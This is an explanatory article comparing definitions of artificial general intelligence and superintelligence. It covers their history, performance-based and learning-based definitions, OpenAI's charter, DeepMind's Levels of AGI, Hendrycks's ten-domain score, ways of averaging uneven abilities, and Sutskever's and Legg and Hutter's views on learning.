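# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: learning ability, the threshold of surpassing all humanity, and what the definitions do to forecasts

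## What the terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with roughly human-level ability across most mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than humans in virtually all cognitive fields. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that affects society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever the system's abilities. Several companies pursue AGI as their stated goal. None of the three terms has an agreed threshold, though researchers, investors and officials often use them as if they did. Two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may be expecting quite different machines, so part of the apparent disagreement about the pace of research is about what the terms mean.

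Two short definitions from 2022 show most of the disagreement. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was speaking with Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, at what Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era* describes as a day-long summit with researchers and entrepreneurs from leading AI organisations. Altman called AGI the equivalent of a median human you could hire as a co-worker, able to do anything you would be happy to have a remote colleague do at a computer. That included "learning how to go be a doctor", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. The article places the remark on Lex Fridman's podcast, apparently in error, since Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of the Greylock recording, includes the co-worker definition.

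Retellings of the exchange add that the mark of an AGI is the meta-skill of learning, the general ability to acquire whatever skill a new task requires, rather than any particular milestone. They also add that superintelligence is a system smarter than all of humanity put together. The two definitions use different scales, since AGI here means an ordinary person's capacity to become competent, while superintelligence is a comparison with some eight billion people and everything they know between them. Altman has also used a lower standard for superintelligence. In September 2025, he said that scientific discoveries humans cannot make on their own would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). A system could make such a discovery in one branch of chemistry and still fall far short of humanity as a whole.

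### From narrow AI to AGI

The founders of AI research aimed for general intelligence from the beginning. The Dartmouth summer project, which John McCarthy initiated in 1955, covered reasoning, language and machines that improve themselves, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of these terms. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can.

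Also in 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good set a much higher standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; later writers speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A machine could far surpass every individual in every field and still achieve less than thousands of specialists working together, so Good's definition is less demanding than that of superintelligence in the 2022 conversation.

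Simon's twenty years passed, and no such machine was close. Funding agencies had grown sceptical in the 1970s, and by the 1990s mainstream researchers had turned to specific sub-problems, such as speech recognition, where they could show results. The systems they built were narrow. A program that played excellent backgammon could not use that skill to play chess or read a letter.

The term AGI, in the usage that caught on, was a reaction against this kind of work, but its earliest known appearance was in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud that discussed fully automated military production and operations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any operation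 that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-author of the 2026 paper, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Accounts of the date vary. The jasmi.news essay gives 2002, and TRT World gives 2007, the year the book came out.

Goertzel wanted a name that would gather a research community and set it apart from what he and Pennachin called "run-of-the-mill" AI research. They loosely defined AGI as AI systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. Learning was therefore part of the definition from the start, fifteen years before Altman's remark, but Goertzel and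 Pennachin did not specify a person or group for the systems to match or a level of skill for them to reach.

The comparison with humans came from other sources. Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer, proposed an employment test that measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Legg, with Marcus Hutter, originally characterised intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without mentioning people. In 2023 he explained that he too had moved to human-level benchmarks, because he saw the human as the natural reference machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its best-known definition, as intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.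 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, promoted the term transformative AI, which does not specify which human abilities a system has.

The jasmi.news essay describes this history as a shift towards what is measurable and achievable, and away from the ability to generalise to any new task. Statements from OpenAI's leadership only partly support this. Altman's 2022 answer went against the shift by making learning central, but a later definition of his, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, does not mention learning.

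### Four questions inside each definition

Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions of AGI mattered little while it was far away, but become relevant as it gets closer. The definitions differ mainly in how broad a system's abilities must be, how good it must be, whom it is compared with, and whether they measure present skill or the ability to learn.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality used in machine learning, including variety of tasks, goals and input data, and success on material absent from training. A system can be general in one sense but not another, as when a translation system accepts speech, print and handwriting but performs a narrow range of tasks. OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work, which leaves out whatever people do unpaid. It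 also requires only "most" of that work, so a system could fail at a large share of it and still qualify. Altman's definition describes a co-worker at a computer, so it does not require robots.

The required level of skill ranges from acceptable in Nilsson's test to far beyond anyone's in Good's definition. A single level is hard to apply to current systems because their capability is jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Averaging over tasks would hide the weaknesses that may stop a system from doing a whole job. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a profile of ten cognitive faculties, each compared separately with human scores.

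The comparison group can be a median person, the best expert, a large organisation or all humanity, and this choice can matter more than the level. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes superintelligence as vastly exceeding any human being across any task, which is close to Good's standard and well below surpassing all humanity combined. "Median human" is ambiguous because it could mean the median adult, who cannot practise medicine, or the median member of a profession, such as a doctor. Altman's definition avoids this problem by including the ability to learn. An employer who hires an average person gets little specialist skill on the first day, and hires mainly for what that person can learn to do.

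The definitions differ most over whether they are based on skill or learning. Performance definitions are based on what a system can do now on a stated set of tasks, while learning definitions are based on how well it can become good at tasks it cannot yet do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the same contrast as the ability to do many predefined tasks versus the capability to be trained for any task. Suppose one system passes tests for a thousand occupations, having trained on all of them, but fails at the next occupation however much instruction it receives. Another passes tests for only ten, but after a month with the manuals and some supervision it can pass any test an ordinary graduate could. The first is closer to AGI by a performance standard, and the second by a learning standard. François Chollet, who designs tests of abstract reasoning, favors the learning approach. He equates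 intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

The same choice arises for superintelligence. Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, expects the first superintelligence to be a "superhuman learner", according to VentureBeat. The two kinds of definition overlap somewhat. An examiner can set a learning task and score the result, and Burnell and colleagues include learning and memory among their ten faculties.

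The table sets out how the main definitions differ on the four points.

| Definition | How broad | How good | Compared with whom | Present skill or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine (1965) | All intellectual activities | Far better | Any individual, however clever | Skill |
| Gubrud's AGI (1997) | Essentially any operation needing human intelligence | Usable in a human's place | The human brain | Mainly skill; acquires knowledge |
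| Goertzel and Pennachin's AGI (2007) | A variety of problems and contexts | No level given | Nobody | Both |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better | Humans, not further specified | Skill |
| Altman's AGI (2022) | Remote work at a computer | Good enough to hire | A median human | Learning |
| Chollet's intelligence | A stated scope of tasks | A matter of degree | Nobody in particular | Learning |
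| Bostrom's superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better | Humans, not further specified | Skill |
| Altman's superintelligence (2022) | Not stated | Smarter | All humanity together | Not stated |
| Transformative AI | Whatever suffices | Enough to transform society | Past revolutions, not people | Either |

### How a current model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns in two very different ways, so whether today's systems meet a definition based on learning depends on what counts as learning.

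The first is training. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a stretch of text, divided into short pieces known as tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. During training the developer's software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and measures the error. If θ stands for all the parameters, the error over a text is

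L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens; θ),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really occurred. The software then works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to reduce L, and shifts all of them slightly that way: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error. After an enormous number of such steps the parameters hold a great deal of grammar, fact and technique. A further stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds to requests. In one common form, as Hoffman explains in McKinsey's *Food for thought*, the model gives two answers and a human judge picks the better one. Developers also use tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and computer programs, and adjust the parameters in favour of attempts that succeed.

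Then the developer normally freezes the parameters and releases the model. Any learning during use is in-context learning, which draws on material in the model's current input, or context, and doesn't change the stored parameters. For example, a clerk at a firm that sorts its invoices by a private code might paste twelve invoices with their codes into the conversation and ask for the code of a thirteenth. A capable model will often get it right, although the scheme appeared nowhere in its training. In symbols, the model computes p(answer | context; θ), where θ stands for the stored parameters. The twelve examples change the context, and therefore the answer, but not θ.

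So the second kind of learning normally ends with the conversation. When the clerk closes it, the examples drop out of the context. The next conversation starts from the same θ without the invoices, and the model is back to guessing. A model can also take only a limited length of input, so a person's months of experience in a job cannot all be included. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* describes how the user therefore has to supply again, in each session, the background that a competent colleague would already have.

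Developers can partly remedy this by having a product save notes from earlier sessions and put them back into the context later, which is how a chatbot's "memory" commonly works. Notes would be enough for the invoice code, which a person could write down in a few lines. It is less clear that they could replace the judgement an engineer gains from working on one large program for a year. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, Altman has called present memory features the "GPT-2 era of memory", a reference to a 2019 OpenAI model that its successors soon far surpassed. Developers can also train the model further on new material. But one set of parameters usually serves many users, new training can damage old skills, and a changed model needs fresh testing, so companies do this in occasional updates rather than after every conversation.

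The missing ability is called continual learning, which means that what a system learns on one task during use stays available for later ones. Altman described it in the 2022 conversation as still to come, and *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), a summary of interviews with AI leaders from January 2026, lists it among the things that current systems lack. How much this gap matters depends on the definition. Someone who hires a median human in January expects that person to know the job by June, so a system that starts afresh every morning is a poor match for Altman's co-worker, however quickly it learns within the day. OpenAI's charter does not require continual learning, so a system that retained nothing from its work could meet its definition if training had already supplied enough of the skills.

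## AGI as a fixed level of performance

Under a performance definition such as the one in OpenAI's charter, a system qualifies by meeting a standard, however it gained the ability. This approach is most useful to people who cannot agree on what intelligence is. Two researchers may disagree about whether language models understand what they write, but they can still count the same errors in a hundred translated contracts. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced a scale of "Levels of AGI", compared nine earlier definitions and argued against relying on a machine's inner workings. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", for example, requires a program to actually be a mind, and scientists have no agreed way to test for that.

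Fixed tasks also allow comparison over time, because testers can give next year's model the same work as this year's. They make false claims of AGI easy to refute as well. Morris and colleagues write that a critic can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Even someone who cares mainly about learning has to measure it through performance, because testers can observe only what a system can do after it has learned. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, uses a definition close to the charter's, with an emphasis on measurable task performance.

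### The OpenAI charter

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues acknowledge that economic value could serve as a measure, and governments already collect statistics on jobs and wages. But applying the definition requires making several choices that OpenAI left open.

Whether a system does "most" work depends on whether we count occupations, workers or wages. If an economy has 100 occupations and a system outperforms people in 60 of them, all desk jobs, those 60 might employ 40 per cent of workers and pay 55 per cent of wages. The system would then do most of the work by occupations or wages, but not by workers. Occupations also change, because once software does a task cheaply, employers stop paying people for it and new jobs appear. A system that outperforms people in most of the jobs of 2018 might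 therefore not do so in most of those of 2028. Some abilities have no clear price. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, though either may have indirect economic value, through the sales of a novel or the success of a chief executive.

The word "humans" is just as open to interpretation. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the same complaint about "human-level AI", which doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. Sarma and colleagues require performance at or above human level, which a system could reach by matching an ordinary worker. Morris and colleagues equate the charter's definition with a much higher level on their own scale, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In accountancy, that is the difference between matching an average accountant and matching one in the top 1%.

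The charter's definition does not include cost. A system could draft better contracts than a lawyer but find few customers because each contract takes $5,000 of computing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more affordably than people. It is unclear whether the charter covers physical tasks. Nursing, building and cooking are economically valuable, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not have such work in mind.

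It is also unclear whether a system must do the work or only be able to. A law that lets only human doctors write prescriptions could indefinitely keep a system that excels at medicine from being employed. OpenAI has also used different wordings. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

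### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its rows give performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns, narrow and general, give the range of tasks the system does to that standard. A general system receives the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
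|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
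| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

The ratings date from September 2023. Language models were then Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they were rated Emerging AGI overall. A September 2025 revision renamed the fourth level, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings.

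From the second level upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is measured against that of people literate and fluent in English. Competent AGI therefore requires a broader range of skills than any human has. A gifted person might match the median translator, but is unlikely to match the median tax lawyer, organic chemist and film editor as well. Altman's median co-worker needs only the ability to learn one of these skills.

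The grid rests on six principles, several of which settle questions the charter leaves open. A definition should concern capabilities rather than processes, and should cover both performance and generality. It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones, which Morris and colleagues count as a bonus to generality. It should depend on whether a system could do the work, not on whether it is in use, because law and social custom may delay its use. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically. And the definition should mark stages on a path instead of one endpoint, as the levels of driving automation do. Altman expressed a similar view in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

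The charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, while this framework rates autonomy on a separate scale that runs from no AI through tool, consultant and collaborator to fully independent agent. Greater capability makes higher degrees of autonomy possible, and the people who deploy a system decide how much to allow.

Levels of AGI defines AGI by performance, but its definition includes learning. Morris and colleagues call learning a metacognitive ability, one that concerns a system's control of its own thinking, and group it with knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. They consider learning essential to generality because developers cannot prepare a system for every use. They also expect that once a system gains the ability to learn new skills, it may move faster to the next level. It is less clear how this requirement would affect a rating, because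 the grid has no separate mark for learning and the paper leaves open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to count as general.

Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, list of tasks or pass mark for their grid. They guess only that the required share of tasks would be very high but probably below 100 per cent. Two laboratories could therefore apply the grid to the same model and assign it different levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality in place of the grid's two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, when systems differ in how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are.

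### Ten domains and a score out of 100

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues specified a set of tasks and a way to calculate a score from them. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To decide which abilities that covers, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Most modern intelligence tests are based on this theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left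 out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and the AGI score is the sum:

AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, with each s between 0 and 10.

A score of 100 per cent means AGI. The points in each domain are split among narrow abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

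| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
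| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate or react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Mathematics and reasoning account for thirteen of the thirty points between the models. Sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, account for another ten. Scores in three domains did not change. Both models have stronger successors, so the 57 per cent score describes the AI of 2025.

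The zero for storing new memories is the most important result for the question of learning. The tests in this domain measure whether a system can retain new information, such as a person's name from yesterday's meeting, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a formatting rule from earlier in the week. A model with frozen parameters retains none of this once it leaves the context. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the condition to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

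Hendrycks and colleagues also object to the usual remedies, which they call "capability contortions". Developers make up for missing long-term memory with very large contexts that hold an entire program's code or weeks of correspondence. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Developers also attach search tools to models that state falsehoods from memory. Supporters of Levels of AGI might reply that the method should not matter, since their first principle concerns capabilities and not processes. On this view, a system that uses saved notes to give the right address can recall the address. The two positions differ in practice only on work for which the notes are not enough, so tests lasting weeks would do more to settle the matter than tests lasting an afternoon.

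The score gives learning limited weight. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, which GPT-5 failed, is worth one. A system that never retained anything could therefore reach 90 per cent. A full score means mastery of every tested area, which is more than a university degree implies, but it does not mean the combined expertise of all educated people. Nor does it mean economic usefulness. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a criterion, including the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

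Grading involves judgement because the definition specifies tasks and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, so different people may score the same model differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, rates the approach highly for its tested methods and precise comparison group, but finds that it leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when a person prompts it. Such a system would clearly fall short under the charter, which requires high autonomy.

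### Profiles against human baselines

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, set out in a paper dated March 2026 and posted to a public research archive in May, is partly a response to such scores. Burnell and colleagues list the work of Hendrycks's group among earlier efforts that don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their ten faculties overlap with that group's ten domains, but include attention, metacognition and social cognition, and separate learning from memory. They define learning as acquiring knowledge or skill, in any of six ways that include practice, watching others and the consequences of one's own actions, and memory as keeping it. This separation helps with diagnosis, because a system that learns a filing rule in minutes and loses it overnight has a different fault from one that never learns the rule.

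In the proposed evaluation, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, from a private set that its developers have not seen. An independent party audits both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might score at the 95th percentile in reasoning, the 60th in perception and the 15th in learning. Burnell and colleagues would report these figures side by side, with the uncertainty in each, because a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

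Burnell and colleagues do not add the figures up or set a pass mark. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

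The sample represents adults in general, while Levels of AGI compares systems with people who have the relevant skill. A system could know more medicine than most of the sample and still know less than the median doctor. It could therefore score above the sample's median in all ten faculties without reaching the Competent level, even though both frameworks come from Google DeepMind.

Tools complicate both groups of tests. Burnell and colleagues would test a product with whatever tools it includes, because developers increasingly build tools in and disclose little about how the parts fit together. But a question about a historical event no longer measures memory if the system can look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues would decide case by case whether to allow tools, and would give human participants the same ones. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and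 network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a tenth of intelligence.

So far the framework is a plan for measurement. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning. Learning, the ability that matters most to Altman's definition, is therefore among the hardest to score at present.

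### What an average hides

A single score is hard to interpret when a system's abilities are uneven. For example, two hypothetical systems would both average 60% if system A scored 60% in each of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and retention of new information, and system B scored 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% in those same abilities.

Systems A and B both average 60, but their chances of completing a given task can differ. Suppose each score is the chance of getting a step right, and a job has four steps, one for each ability, with independent errors. System A completes the job with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent, and System B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 4 per cent. On a single mathematics problem the order reverses, because B solves it nine times in ten and A only six.

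Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, deals with this by varying the kind of average. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the general formula is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, in which a strength fully offsets a weakness of the same size. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity.

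| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, p = 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, p = 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean, p = −1 | 60 | 28 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 10 |

Fourati applied the method to the published domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, while Hendrycks's table lists 57. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16 and its harmonic mean was 0. Averaged over all values of p between −1 and 1, GPT-5 scored 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent.

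These lower figures need some caution. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's score of 16 depends on the number chosen. If it were a thousand times larger, the score would be about 32. The calculation shows that one missing ability can dominate any strict measure, but it gives no reason to regard 24 per cent as the true distance to AGI.

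Another way to prevent strengths from offsetting weaknesses is to set a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that require a system to pass a threshold in every family of abilities, judged by its worst result in that family. The drawback is that progress on anything but the weakest result leaves the rating unchanged.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that the total score could mislead, since a system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term storage, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain as well. Their definition also requires 100 per cent, which a system can't reach if it fails in any domain. The average therefore misleads mainly at lower scores, when people take 57 per cent to mean more than halfway to AGI. The method doesn't imply that the remaining points will take as much time or effort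 as the earlier ones.

### Weights, human tests and leaked questions

Scoring generality requires choosing how much each ability counts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychometric theory but keeps only five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half the generality score. A system with perfect reasoning and no body would get 50 per cent under this scheme, while Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for the missing body. They say that equal weights emphasise breadth and that other schemes could be reasonable.

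The choice of weights largely determines how far a model's score is from 100. If memory storage carried 30 per cent of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. But no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 equals or beats it in every domain.

A deeper doubt is whether human tests suit machines at all. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can infer much from a short battery. Such inferences are much less reliable for a jagged system, which may solve hard probability problems but be unable to say which of two musical notes is higher. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests made for people might not measure the same things in machines. To rely less on inference, Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities directly. Burnell and colleagues concede that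 researchers still have to establish how weakness in a given faculty affects a system's practical work.

Published questions can also leak into training data, by accident or because a developer wants a better result. Even without leaks, tests saturate, meaning that the best systems all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Hendrycks and colleagues propose rewording questions and using the best tests available at the time, while Burnell and colleagues rely on private questions. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to.

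These remedies make scores harder to compare, since a 70 on this year's questions may not reflect the same ability as a 70 on last year's. Testers can help by giving each new set of questions to people and expressing results as percentiles of human performance. Examination boards face a similar problem and have statistical methods for putting different exams on one scale. Burnell and colleagues suggest one of these methods, item response theory, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of whoever answers it.

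*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's 2019 argument that enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general reasoning ability. Keeping test questions private does not fully answer this objection, because a company could hire experts to write thousands of practice problems in a field, train a system on them, and do well on unseen questions of the same type. To rule this out, testers would have to set types of task the developer had not prepared for, and the results would then depend much more on how well the system handles what is new to it.

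## AGI as the ability to learn

A test made of tasks that a developer could not prepare for mostly measures a system's ability to learn, and some researchers think AGI should always have meant this ability. They argue that any list of skills is finite and goes out of date. A list of office skills from 1960 would include shorthand but not spreadsheets, so a system that had mastered every item would be little use in an office now. The typists of 1960 could cope with the change because they could learn. Nobody is born able to keep accounts or fit a boiler, and few adults can do both, but most could train for one or the other. If people count as general because they can learn jobs, rather than because they already know them, then a definition of general AI should be based on the ability to learn.

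Developers can get a high score by training a program on practice data or, as Chollet adds in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by writing expert knowledge into it by hand. Chollet describes skill as the output of intelligence, just as a road is the output of a road-building company. One finished road shows little about whether the company could build another over different ground.

Much earlier, the psychologist Herbert Woodrow had defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". In discussing this definition, Legg and Hutter ask in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts faster, while the adult makes fewer mistakes. They trace disagreement over this question to time scale. Someone who solves a hard problem at once may have seen it before, and with unlimited time, even trying every possible answer will succeed.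 They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

### Sutskever's 15-year-old

The most quoted version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a human being is not an AGI. He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by continual learning.

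Sutskever blames the confusion on history. The term AGI began as a reaction to narrow programs, so it came to mean an AI that can do everything. Pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training, then seemed to confirm that a finished, all-knowing system was the natural goal, because more of it made a model better at almost everything at once. He thinks both ideas went too far.

Sutskever would instead build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who doesn't know very much yet and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Once released, the system would go through a period of trial and error on the job. Patel read the OpenAI charter as describing a mind that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed that he instead meant one that can learn to do every job. Both men call this learner a superintelligence. Altman's definition of AGI requires only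 a median person's ability to learn, so it would already include this system, and the two labels largely overlap here.

Sutskever argues that current models are poor learners by comparing them with people. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the field. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed good eyes and quick movement for hundreds of millions of years. It is a much weaker explanation for our ability to learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that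 people have a better general method of learning than models do, not just better starting knowledge.

This is an inference from everyday examples, not a measurement. The 100-hour student had also spent years reading, arguing and solving other problems, and a fair comparison would count those years. Any measure of learning has to separate what a learner starts with from what it gains, which has proved hard to do mathematically.

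### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter start from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They describe every test as an exchange in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing well. The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in.

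In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, guessing one head is right only 18 per cent of the time, and guessing two is right 81 per cent of the time. An agent that notices the bias and changes its guess earns far more than one that keeps guessing one head. The score counts only reward, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment usually has to learn in order to earn it.

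The full measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in E.

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, a rule that takes everything observed so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward π gets in environment μ, averaged over chance events. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

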